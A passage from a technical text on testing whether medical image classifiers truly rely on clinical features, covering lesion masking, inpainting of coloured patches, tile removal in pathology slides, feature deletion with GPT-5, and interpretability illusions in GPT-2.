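An experimenter can also remove the feature from the image instead of changing the network. This avoids the search for the right unit, because a dermatologist can point to an irregular border without knowing the network's activations. But the experimenter has to fill the space where the feature was, and the replacement can itself cause a misclassification or add new information.

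### Hiding the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid more and more of the lesion in magnified photographs of the skin. For each degree of hiding, they trained a network to tell melanomas from benign lesions and tested it on images altered in the same way. The follow-up by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, lists the scores and adds a second series. In that series, they also replaced everything around the lesion with the average of the training images, so that all images had the same background. These are the results on 2,594 images from the ISIC archive, a large public collection:

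| Version of the images | AUROC, own background | AUROC, same background |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline still visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Rectangle enlarged to about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

A network given only the outer part of each image still reached an AUROC of 0.711. When the researchers blacked out the whole image, the AUROC was 0.50, the level expected by chance. They compare their results with an AUROC of 0.67 for 157 dermatologists, but the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is only approximate.

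The last version still reveals the lesion's position and, for large lesions, its size, because the rectangle was centred on the lesion and grew when a lesion needed more cover. The 2019 paper is therefore not quite right that this version contains nothing a doctor could use to apply the ABCD criteria. In the second series, where the background is the same everywhere, the images in the last row differ only in the size and position of the rectangle, yet the AUROC is 0.598, so the mask itself helped the network a little.

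The surroundings helped more when the lesion was hidden. Making the background uniform lowered the AUROC by 11.3 points when the large rectangle covered the lesion, but by only 4.8 points when the lesion was visible. To find out what in the surroundings helped, Bissoto and colleagues in 2020 marked seven things that can appear in such photographs: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Networks trained to detect them could still do so with 90% of the image hidden, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.98. But none of the seven correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A network might combine several weak cues, or it might use differences between cameras that people don't notice. Bissoto and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely.

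### Removal with and without retraining

The score of 0.711 shows that the surroundings in this collection contain information about the diagnosis, but not that an ordinary skin classifier uses it. The network that reached this score was trained on images without lesions, so it could learn only from what was left. A network trained on full images may not use the surroundings, because the lesion predicts the diagnosis better.

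Retraining nevertheless addresses a real problem with masking. When a network trained on full images is given a partly masked one, its prediction may change because the mask is unfamiliar rather than because the network relied on what was underneath. Remove and retrain (ROAR) deals with this by masking the training images too and training a new network on them. The mask is then familiar, so a fall in accuracy means that the images have lost useful information. ROAR is meant for comparing methods that rank pixels by importance, and it has a serious drawback as a test of reliance, as an invented example shows.

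Suppose every melanoma in a collection has an irregular border and a ruler beside it, and no mole has either. One network uses only the border and another only the ruler. The experimenter smooths all the borders, and we assume the smoothing leaves no visible trace.

| What the original network uses | AUROC, border removed at test time | AUROC, border removed and network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Border | 0.5 | 1 |
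| Ruler | 1 | 1 |

Removing the feature at test time distinguishes the two networks, but retraining without it can't, because retraining replaces both with a new network that learns to use the ruler. The rest of DETR probably learned during training to make up for its missing encoder layers in the same way.

Retraining can still show how much the rest of the image could contribute. If a network trained only on the surroundings had an AUROC of 0.5, an ordinary classifier would probably get little from them, except perhaps by combining them with the lesion, for example by comparing the lesion's colour with the skin's.

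In *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag hid the area around the lesion instead of the lesion itself. They used 7,818 images of melanomas and moles and trained new networks for each mask. The AUROC was 0.948 with full images, 0.937 with the outer 30% hidden, and 0.930 with only the lesion and a narrow margin visible. The lesion therefore contained almost all the information these networks needed. Bissoto's results show that networks can also diagnose moderately well from the surroundings alone. When two parts of the image carry overlapping information, retraining can't reveal which part an existing classifier relies on, so the experimenter has to alter the images at test time.

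### Masks and inpainting

Masking part of an image at test time can produce an input unlike those the network was trained on, just as ablation inside the network can produce an implausible activation. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, warn that grey boxes can make a network behave erratically. A black rectangle on skin could resemble a very dark lesion. Blurring is gentler, but Bissoto and colleagues point out that it may have little or no effect when the classifier chooses only between benign and malignant.

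Inpainting fills the hole with content that fits the rest of the picture. A second network learns to do this by restoring small regions that the experimenter has hidden in intact images. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used inpainting to test whether classifiers relied on coloured patches, which are calibration charts visible in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they took from the ISIC archive and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained the inpainting network only on images without such patches, so that it would learn to produce skin. They also slightly enlarged the mask over each patch, because the network might have used any remaining coloured rim to restore the patch.

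First, they checked the method on images without a coloured patch by inpainting a random ellipse near the edge, which serves the same purpose as a random removal inside the network. The classifier's recall for malignant images fell from 0.902 to 0.870, mostly because of a few images with large changes. In many of these, the ellipse had covered part of the lesion. In a few others, it had covered ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this collection, so the earlier invented example of a ruler may be a real confounder here.

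Inpainting is harder when the target is a clinical feature. To remove an irregular border, the experimenter has to decide what the lesion would look like with a regular one. Filling in the indentations makes the lesion larger, and cutting off the projections makes it smaller, so either edit changes its diameter, another of the ABCD criteria. An inpainting network trained on melanomas might also replace the irregular border with another irregular one.

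### Inserting coloured patches into malignant images

Nauta and colleagues inpainted the coloured patches in benign test images and pasted such patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out those where the patch would have covered the lesion. They then repeated both tests on a classifier they had retrained after inpainting every coloured patch in the training images.

| Change to the test images | Recall measured | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
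|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch removed | Benign | 0.999 to 0.788 | 0.999 to 0.993 |
| Coloured patch inserted | Malignant | 0.886 to 0.191 | 0.839 to 0.512 |

The original classifier recognised about 320 of the 361 malignant images before the patch was inserted and 69 afterwards. The patch was therefore often sufficient for a benign classification, even when the rest of the image indicated cancer. It was rarely necessary, since the classifier still recognised 79% of the benign images without it. Nauta and colleagues suggest that doctors may have used the charts more often beside lesions that were clearly benign, which would make those images easy to classify without the chart.

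An inserted patch also covers some skin. As a control, the researchers inpainted the same area without adding a patch. The large drops in probability disappeared, so the patch itself must have caused them.

Inserting a coloured patch lowered the original classifier's recall by 70 percentage points, but it is uncertain how much of that drop the shortcut explains. The same change lowered the retrained classifier's recall by 33 points, even though its training images had no coloured patches from which to learn the shortcut. Nauta and colleagues think this may have happened because the patch was unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity should have affected the original classifier less, because its benign training images included such patches. The 37-point difference between the classifiers is therefore a reasonable cautious estimate of the shortcut's effect. Removing the patches gives a clearer result, because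 it hardly affected the retrained classifier.

### Removing tissue from a slide

Slide classifiers often allow a removal that leaves no hole. They cut a slide into thousands of tiles, turn each tile into a list of activations $h_i$ with a pre-trained network, and combine the lists without regard to their order or position. In the most common design, attention-based multiple-instance learning, the combination is a weighted average:

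$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The network calculates the score $s_i$ from tile $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the tile's attention weight. Since the number of tiles varies from slide to slide, an experimenter can drop some tiles and run the classifier on the rest. The remaining weights then rise so that they still sum to one.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues call their version of this method HIPPO. They tested it on classifiers that detect metastases, tumours that have spread from the breast, in lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Of the 129 test slides, 80 were normal, 22 contained large metastases and 27 contained small ones. Pathologists had outlined the tumour on each of the 49 positive slides.

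To test whether the tumour was necessary, the researchers removed every tile that touched an outline, which made negative the correct answer. To test whether it was sufficient, they kept only the tumour tiles in one test and added them to each normal slide in another, which made 3,920 combinations. The table gives the results for classifiers built on five of the six pre-trained networks in the study. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for positive slides and the recall for negative slides.

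| Pre-trained network | Balanced accuracy, intact slides | Negative after tumour removal (%) | Positive with tumour alone (%) | Positive with tumour added to normal slide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 73 | 98 | 98 |
| Virchow2 | 0.96 | 92 | 96 | 92 |
| Phikon | 0.96 | 86 | 98 | 95 |
| CTransPath | 0.89 | 92 | 96 | 90 |
| RetCCL | 0.77 | 88 | 82 | 63 |

The classifier built on UNI made no errors on the intact slides, but it still reported metastases on 13 of the 49 slides after the tumour was removed, a fault that could not be seen from its accuracy on the intact slides. The researchers had picked the best of five training runs on these same test slides, so the perfect score somewhat overstates the classifier's accuracy, but that doesn't explain the 13 false detections.

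The figures after tumour removal are harder to interpret for the less accurate classifiers. The classifier built on RetCCL had already missed 19 of the 49 metastases on the intact slides, which means that many of its negative calls after the removal were not new. An experimenter should count the positive calls that turned negative, rather than all the slides called negative at the end.

Tissue close to the tumour explains part of the UNI result. When the researchers also removed everything within 1,024 micrometres of the outlines, the share of negative calls rose from 73% to 88%. They then added rings of this tissue, without the tumour, to normal slides. The rings from 10 of the 49 positive slides produced a positive prediction on average. The surrounding tissue may react to the tumour in a way the classifier has learned to recognise, which would be a real sign of disease. The pathologists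 may also have drawn some outlines too tightly. Neither explanation accounts for the 6 slides that remained positive after the wider removal, because the tissue left on them lay more than a millimetre from any outlined tumour. Those slides may contain tumour that nobody marked, or differ from the normal ones in some general way, such as staining. The researchers could check the ring experiment for the same problem by instead adding tissue from far outside the outlines on the positive slides.

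HIPPO removes whole tiles, each 128 micrometres wide. A tile of tumour includes the shapes of the cells, their arrangement, the supporting tissue and any immune cells among them, so the test can show that a classifier relies on tumour tissue, but not which clinical feature of the tumour it uses. An experimenter could remove cribriform glands from a prostate slide by dropping the tiles that contain them, but would also lose everything else in those tiles.

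### Small tumours and fat

The slides in this collection have about 10,250 tiles on average. If a metastasis is confined to one tile and all the other tiles have an attention score of 0, the tumour tile needs a score of about 9.2 to receive half of the total attention weight.

When the researchers added the same tumour tile to each of the 80 normal slides, the UNI classifier missed it in 33 cases, CTransPath in 28 and Virchow2 in 24. The other three classifiers found it every time. The researchers conclude that some classifiers may miss small metastases. However, a single tile is a poor basis for ranking the classifiers. RetCCL detected this tile on every slide but recognised only 40% of the small metastases when the researchers added them whole to normal slides, while UNI recognised 96%. The classifiers improved with more tumour tiles, and most levelled off at about 16 tiles, or 0.26 square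 millimetres.

A harder test searched for the tumour tiles that had the least effect and added them one at a time. In some cases, the added tumour reached 1.5 square millimetres before the classifier classified the slide as positive. This is a worst case because the search selected the least recognisable tissue, but it shows that a classifier can miss an area of tumour far larger than 16 average tiles.

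Other tissue on a slide can also prevent a correct call. The CTransPath classifier missed the metastasis on one slide, where its attention was strongest on fat. Removing the fat made the prediction positive and moved the attention to the tumour. The weighted average could explain this, since high scores for fat leave less weight for everything else. The researchers then added this fat to the other 48 positive slides. It turned a correct call into a miss on 5 slides for RetCCL, 2 each for UNI and REMEDIS (the sixth pre-trained network), and 1 each for Phikon and CTransPath. The fat therefore caused the original error but seldom caused the same error elsewhere. Adding the same number of ordinary lymph node tiles would show whether the effect is specific to fat.

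### Comparison with attention maps

Pathologists often receive an attention map as an explanation of the classifier's answer. The map colours each tile by its weight $\alpha_i$, but a high weight only means that the tile contributes strongly to the average $h$. In later layers, that contribution may have no effect on the answer or may favour the opposite one.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues demonstrated the first possibility with an artificial confounder. They inserted a blue square into every negative slide to imitate a pathologist's marker, then trained a classifier on these slides and the positive ones, which classified every test slide correctly. On positive slides, the attention map highlighted the metastases, but removing them did not change the predictions. Anyone relying on the map would have concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise tumour.

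This example also shows that an experimenter can't test the effect of a missing feature by removing it. The classifier seems to have called a slide positive because it lacked a blue square. When the researchers searched a positive slide for influential tiles, they found only small effects spread over the whole slide. The direct test would be to insert a blue square into a positive slide and see whether the prediction turns negative, as with the coloured patches.

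Among 256 breast cancer slides that survival classifiers rated as high risk, the 1% of tiles with the most attention lowered the predicted risk in 102. Attention weights are always positive, so an attention map can't show whether a tile raises or lowers the predicted risk.

Another comparison is less fair, although its result favours HIPPO even more strongly. It used 38 slides on which the classifier had missed a mutation in IDH, a gene whose status helps to classify gliomas. Removing the 20% of tiles with the most attention corrected 16% of these errors, while removing the 20% selected by HIPPO's search corrected 76%. The search selects tiles by how much their removal raises the predicted probability of a mutation, which is also the measure of success in this comparison, so it was bound to have an advantage. The result is still useful for locating the tissue behind a particular error.

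### Equalising colour

Some features have no location. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Analysis of Pathological Image Enables Interpretable Prediction for Microsatellite Instability*, studied networks that predict microsatellite instability, a build-up of DNA errors in tumours whose repair system has failed. Doctors test for it because it affects the choice of treatment. To find out whether the networks used colour, they gave every tile in the test set the same mean colour and ran the trained networks again. For each of the red, green and blue channels, the new value of a pixel was

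$$x' = x - \bar x_{\text{tile}} + \bar x_{\text{all}}$$

where $\bar x_{\text{tile}}$ is the mean over the tile and $\bar x_{\text{all}}$ the mean over all tiles. The AUROC, originally 0.80 to 0.84, fell by 0.11 for preserved samples of colorectal cancer, 0.12 for frozen ones and 0.14 for stomach cancer.

Because the mean colour was removed at test time, the result applies to the networks that Zhu and colleagues had trained. But mean colour depends on both the tissue and the staining. The usual stains colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, so a tile crowded with immune cells is bluer than one without them. Immune cells are a known sign of microsatellite instability, so removing the mean colour may have removed part of a clinical feature. It may also have removed differences in staining, although standard colour normalisation beforehand had probably reduced these. We can't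 tell from the fall in AUROC how much each contributed.

The alteration itself could have caused some of the fall in AUROC. A tile with large empty areas is very light, and shifting it to the overall mean tints those areas. To measure this effect, an experimenter could give each tile the mean colour of another tile, chosen first from patients with the same diagnosis and then from all patients. Both versions would alter the tiles by similar amounts, but only the second would break the link between colour and diagnosis. The difference in AUROC between the two versions would be better evidence of reliance on colour than the original fall.

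The test sets were also small. With 30% of the patients held out, each contained only about 20 with microsatellite instability. A single AUROC of 0.81 from so few patients has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.12. The interval for the fall in AUROC is narrower because both measurements use the same patients. AUROC fell in all three cases, but the exact sizes of the falls remain uncertain.

### Deleting features from a written description

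When the input is text, an experimenter can delete a named feature without altering any pixels. In *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs*, Mahmood and Mohy-ud-Din (2025) used software to measure gliomas on the MRI scans of 1,427 patients. They wrote each patient's measurements into a structured file and asked GPT-5, a general language model from OpenAI, whether the tumour had an IDH mutation. GPT-5 received no scans and no additional training. Then they deleted one group of measurements at a time and asked again.

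Astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas in this collection have the mutation, while glioblastomas don't. GPT-5 chose only between "mutant" and "wildtype", but the researchers report recall for each tumour type. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the mean of the recall for all mutant tumours and the recall for glioblastomas.

| Measurements deleted | Astrocytoma | Oligodendroglioma | Glioblastoma | Balanced accuracy |
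|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Volumes of the tumour's parts | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Location | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Pressure on surrounding brain | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| T2–FLAIR mismatch | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Shape and margin | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Deleting the volumes caused by far the largest drop in performance. The share of glioblastomas that GPT-5 recognised fell from 87% to 44%, while the share of mutant tumours it recognised barely rose. GPT-5 therefore relied on the volumes, which include the size of the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye. This part is typically larger in glioblastomas.

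The T2–FLAIR mismatch is a difference in brightness between two types of MRI image, and when present it is strong evidence of an IDH mutation. Deleting it nevertheless raised recall to 0.92 for both types of mutant tumour and lowered recall for glioblastomas, probably because many mutant tumours lack the sign and GPT-5 had treated its absence as evidence against a mutation. Without that entry, GPT-5 answered "mutant" more often. Deleting the shape and margin made it answer "wildtype" more often and left balanced accuracy about the same. The full row mainly shows this shift from one answer to the other, although recall for oligodendrogliomas alone would suggest that shape and margin were important for telling the tumours apart.

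The study reports no random deletions, repeated runs or confidence intervals for these results. With 109 oligodendrogliomas, a recall of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08, so the changes of 3 to 5 points in that column may be due to chance. The groups also contain different numbers of entries. An experimenter could delete random sets of the same size as the volume group and see how often glioblastoma recall falls as far as 0.44.

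The deletions also can't show whether a network could find these features in a scan. The software had already measured and named them, so GPT-5 only had to interpret them.

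## What a changed prediction shows

Suppose removing the margin feature lowers glioma recall by 55 points whichever replacement the experimenter uses, and no activity-matched random removal lowers it nearly as much. The experimenter can then conclude that this network relies on the removed activations when it classifies these scans. Another network trained on the same scans might use something else, and this one might behave differently on scans from another hospital. The drop also doesn't show that the feature is named correctly, because "infiltrating margin" is the experimenter's interpretation of the activations.

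A drop in recall can have several other explanations, each with its own check:

| Explanation | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Any removal of that size would lower recall | Remove random features of equal activity |
| Mixed feature | The learned feature also responds to a second pattern | Measure the drop on images without the clinical feature |
| Confounder | The learned feature responds to something else in the same images | Test on images that have only one of the two |
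| Loose label | The learned feature responds to something broader or narrower than its name | Compare its activation with an outline or a measurement |

### Measuring the drop in separate groups of images

Matched random removals, like those in the Gleason experiment, address general damage. To detect a mixed feature, the experimenter has to divide the images into groups and measure the drop in each. Suppose a learned feature labelled "irregular border" responds weakly to irregular borders and strongly to mixed colours. These invented figures give melanoma recall for four groups of equal size:

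| Melanomas with | Intact network (%) | Feature removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular border only | 90 | 86 |
| Mixed colours only | 90 | 52 |
| Both | 90 | 48 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

Ablation lowers recall by 21 points on average. The fall is 38 points on melanomas with mixed colours and a regular border, but only 4 on those with an irregular border alone. This suggests that the fall depends mainly on mixed colours, though an experimenter who saw only the average could easily attribute it to the border. Grouping the melanomas only by border would give falls of 23 points with an irregular border and 19 without, which would cast doubt on that explanation but wouldn't show that colour matters.

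A loose label is harder to notice because the learned feature responds to the clinical feature as well as to things that resemble it. A feature labelled "irregular border" might respond to any long border, including the smooth edge of a large mole. The irregularity measure from *XMorph* can help test the label because it doesn't depend on the lesion's size. Among lesions of similar size, the feature's activation should rise with this measure, and removing the feature should lower the melanoma score most where the border is most irregular. If the effect depends on size instead, the label is wrong.

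### Mammo-SAE: a large drop with uncertain labels

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) removed learned features from classifiers that detect signs of breast cancer. Each classifier adds one layer to the image network of Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on mammograms and their radiology reports. One classifier predicts whether a mammogram shows a mass, and the other predicts suspicious calcification. Nakka studied a pre-trained version, in which only the added layer learns the task, and a fine-tuned version, in which training also adjusts the image network. The data were about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with the location of each finding marked.

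The image network produces 2,048 activations at each position of a grid over the mammogram, and an SAE encodes them as 16,384 features. Nakka trained the SAE only on the fine-tuned calcification classifier but used it for the mass classifiers too. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 2%. With the SAE in place, the fine-tuned classifiers had AUROCs of 0.979 for calcification and 0.855 for mass.

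To choose which features to remove, Nakka averaged the activation of each over all images of a class and all positions:

$$\bar f_k^{(c)} = \frac{1}{|D_c|\,N} \sum_{x \in D_c} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k(x, j)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of training images in class $c$, such as those with a mass, $N$ is the number of positions, and $f_k(x,j)$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $j$ of image $x$. Nakka took the $k$ features with the highest averages in each of the two classes and combined the two lists. The combined list for a top 10 has between 10 and 20 features, depending on how many appear in both. One experiment set all features outside the combined list to zero, and the other set only the listed features to zero. Keeping the top 10 nearly restored the AUROC in several cases. Removing more than the top 10 made it fall sharply.

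Nakka concludes that the classifier relies on a small set of features that match the clinical concept. The experiments support the claim that it relies on a small set, but the evidence that those features match the concept is much weaker. To check where the features were active, Nakka marked the 5% of positions where each was strongest, drew boxes around them and compared these with the marked findings. A box counted as a match if its IoU with the finding was at least 0.25. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1. These are the scores for the ten features with the highest averages on positive images, in the fine-tuned classifiers:

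| Rank by average activation | Score, mass | Score, calcification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.084 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 0.159 | 0.084 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.182 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.278 |

Three of the ten features for "mass" have a score of 0.0. Based on heat maps, Nakka describes the calcification features as well aligned with the findings and the mass features as weakly aligned. But the average score is higher for mass (0.168) than for calcification (0.107).

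As with Network Dissection, the threshold can limit the score. If the marked positions form one region, the box around them covers at least 5% of the image, so a finding smaller than 1.25% of the image can't reach an IoU of 0.25 even when it lies inside the box. This could especially affect calcifications, which are often tiny. But it doesn't explain the three zeros for mass, since four other features scored about 0.3 on the same task.

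### Features that are always active

Ranking features by average activation favours those that are active on every image. Suppose one feature averages 5 on mammograms both with and without a mass, and another averages 1.5 on those with a mass and 0.5 on those without. The first ranks higher, though only the second distinguishes the classes. The selectivity index used earlier to rank units would be 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

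Feature 15699, one of the ten for calcification, seems to be of the first kind. It responds to a background region and is active in both classes, before and after fine-tuning. Nakka takes this as evidence that the classifier partly relies on irrelevant features. Activity alone doesn't show that. If the classifier averages over positions before its last layer, as networks of this type usually do, the feature's contribution to the score of image $x$ is

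$$(w \cdot d_k)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k(x,j)$$

where $w$ contains the weights of the last layer and $d_k$ is the feature's direction. If this contribution were the same for every image, removing the feature would shift all the scores equally and leave the AUROC unchanged. Feature 15699 may vary between images even if its class averages are similar, so it could still matter. Nakka removed features only in groups, and an experimenter would have to remove this one alone to find out.

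The paper reports no random removals either. These would be especially useful here because the top $k$ features have the highest total average activation on a class of any set of that size. A random set of $k$ features would therefore remove less activation, so a fair control would need more features. General damage could explain part of the sharp fall, but not why keeping a small set of features nearly restored the AUROC. That set must contain most of the information the classifier needs to separate the classes. The results show that the classifier relies on these features, but the information in them may not come from the mass itself.

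The marked locations allow a more direct test. An experimenter could set the ten features to zero only inside the box around the mass, and then only outside it. If removing them outside the box caused nearly all the loss of AUROC, the classifier would probably be relying on something other than the mass. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because each position in a network's last grid depends on a wide area of the image, so activations outside the box may still contain information about the mass. In the pre-trained version, the mass and calcification classifiers use the same image network, so the experimenter could also check for general damage by removing the features for mass and seeing whether the detection of calcification suffers as much.

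### Irregular borders and rulers

A confounder may be impossible to detect in the original collection. Take again the invented collection in which every melanoma has both an irregular border and a ruler, and no mole has either. A network has two learned features, $A$ and $B$, whose activations are 0 or 1. It computes the score

$$z = 2A + 2B - 3$$

and labels the lesion a melanoma if the score is above 0. Consider two possible networks with this formula. In the first, $A$ responds to irregular borders and $B$ to rulers. In the second, both respond to rulers.

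In both networks, every melanoma in the collection scores 1 and every mole scores −3. Removing either $A$ or $B$ lowers the melanoma scores to −1, so recall falls from 100% to 0%. An experimenter who had labelled $A$ "irregular border" would see the predicted effect in both networks.

New photographs of melanomas with irregular borders and moles with regular ones, all without rulers, reveal the difference:

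| Measurement | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection: recall, intact | 100% | 100% |
| Original collection: recall, $A$ removed | 0% | 0% |
| Original collection: recall, $B$ removed | 0% | 0% |
| No rulers: AUROC, intact | 1 | 0.5 |
| No rulers: AUROC, $A$ removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No rulers: AUROC, $B$ removed | 1 | 0.5 |

Without rulers, the first network scores melanomas at −1 and moles at −3, so it still ranks melanomas above moles, and removing $A$ destroys that ranking. The second network scores every lesion at −3. Recall would not have distinguished the two networks, because both miss every melanoma when there is no ruler. The first network uses the border, but the border alone isn't enough for it to call a lesion a melanoma.

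Photographs with only one of the two features may be scarce. If 95% of the melanomas with irregular borders have a ruler beside them, a collection with 400 such melanomas has only 20 without one. Those 20 photographs may also come from a clinic with a different camera, so the photographs of moles used for comparison should come from that clinic too. If 20 is too few, the experimenter can inpaint the rulers and check the effect of inpainting itself, as Nauta and colleagues did for the coloured patches.

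### Changing the output through an unused pathway

An intervention can also change a prediction by activating a part of the network that plays no role on real images. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network of three units that copies its input $x$ to its output. The units have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

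$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit is disconnected, because its weight is zero. The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but its activation is always zero. Only the third passes the input on. Makelov and colleagues replace the activations along a direction with those from another input, but projecting out the direction has a similar effect. Take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, and $u = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, which is perpendicular to it:

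| Removed | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(x,\ 0,\ x)$ | $x$ |
| Direction $v$ | $(x/2,\ -x/2,\ x)$ | $0$ |
| Direction $u$ | $(x/2,\ x/2,\ x)$ | $2x$ |
| First and second units | $(0,\ 0,\ x)$ | $x$ |
| Third unit | $(x,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $0$ |

Removing $v$ has the same effect on the output as removing the third unit. The removal changes the dormant unit's activation from 0 to $-x/2$, and the weight of 2 turns this into $-x$, cancelling the third unit's contribution. An experimenter who removed only $v$ would conclude that the network relies on it. But the output doesn't change when the first two units are removed entirely, so the network doesn't normally need either of them.

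Makelov and colleagues also looked for the effect in the language model GPT-2. They gave the model a sentence that names one person twice and another once, which it had to complete with the name that appears once. They trained a direction to represent the order of the names, copied its value from a sentence with the opposite order, and measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong one disappeared. They did this in one of the model's processing blocks and in its residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

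| Activations replaced | Lead lost, block (%) | Lead lost, residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All activations at that point | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, all three replacements reverse the model's preference. In the block, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing everything slightly strengthens the correct answer. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so a trained direction can change the output even in a block that has learned nothing.

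They found the same weakness in a form of removal closer to ablation. In a larger version of GPT-2, subtracting a direction could make the model answer a factual question falsely. After they took the disconnected part out of the direction, subtracting what remained hardly raised the probability of the false answer.

### Objections to the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how networks represent information, and they argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject a correct explanation. When they apply this check to the third unit of the three-unit network, which does pass the input on, only 20% of the effect remains.

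Taking out the disconnected part shortens the direction. Wu and colleagues state that restoring the direction to length 1 would make the loss larger, but in this network it brings back the full effect. Restoring the length also brings back the full effect of $v$, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. Without the restored length, $v$ keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two here, and this part of the objection holds. Removing both of the first two units distinguishes them, if the units are accepted as the network's natural parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that $v$ would look like the correct direction in a different coordinate system.

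Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's block reversed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that losing half of a lead can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average lead in this experiment was much larger, at odds of about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of it on the logarithmic scale would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a considerable effect for one block even if it seldom changes the answer.

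Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts of a layer add up to the effect of replacing the whole layer. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. The same pattern occurs with removal in the three-unit network, where removing $v$ changes the output by $-x$, removing $u$ changes it by $+x$, and removing both leaves it unchanged.

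Changing activations along one direction can have a larger effect than replacing all of them, and the size of the excess depends largely on how the researchers trained the direction. On a task about film reviews, a direction trained to make the new answer as likely as possible had about three times the effect of replacing all the activations. Training the direction to match the effect of full replacement removed most of the excess across the models tested. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their numbers don't carry over to ablation, but choosing a direction by its effect carries a similar risk there. If an experimenter searches for the direction whose removal lowers glioma recall most, the size of the drop is poor evidence that the network normally uses that direction. A direction from a probe or a difference in means avoids this particular problem, because the experimenter chooses it without looking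 at the effect.

### Detecting a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural values and repeating the intervention in other contexts, because a hidden pathway may have no visible effect in one context and change the prediction in another. Distance alone is a poor warning that an intervention depends on such a pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did not change the models' behaviour on any test sentence, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them.

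In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activations was worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), because these interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successful ones did. Trained directions were especially likely to use the pathways. When Liu and Chen trained directions on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathway.

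Their own test limits each unit in the later layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It detected the wrong pathway with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units left their normal range. When the pathway used unusual combinations of ordinary values, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia language models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only in a search that excluded the direction known to work. Hidden pathways therefore seem uncommon in ordinary interventions on these models, though Liu and Chen could count only the ones their test could detect.

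An experimenter could adapt the same test to a tumour classifier. Suppose removing the margin feature changes a scan's label from glioma to meningioma. The experimenter records the range of each later unit's activation on scans that the intact network labels meningioma, then repeats the removal with the later units limited to those ranges. If the network no longer labels the scan meningioma, the original change depended on activations outside the ranges recorded when the intact network gives that label.

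## What an unchanged prediction shows

Removing the margin feature may leave glioma recall at 95% even if the network uses the margin. Another learned feature may carry the same information, later layers may compensate for the loss, or the network may have enough other evidence to give the same label with less confidence. The search may also have picked a feature that is inactive on gliomas, as happened in Bal's artificial network.

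### Two units with the same information

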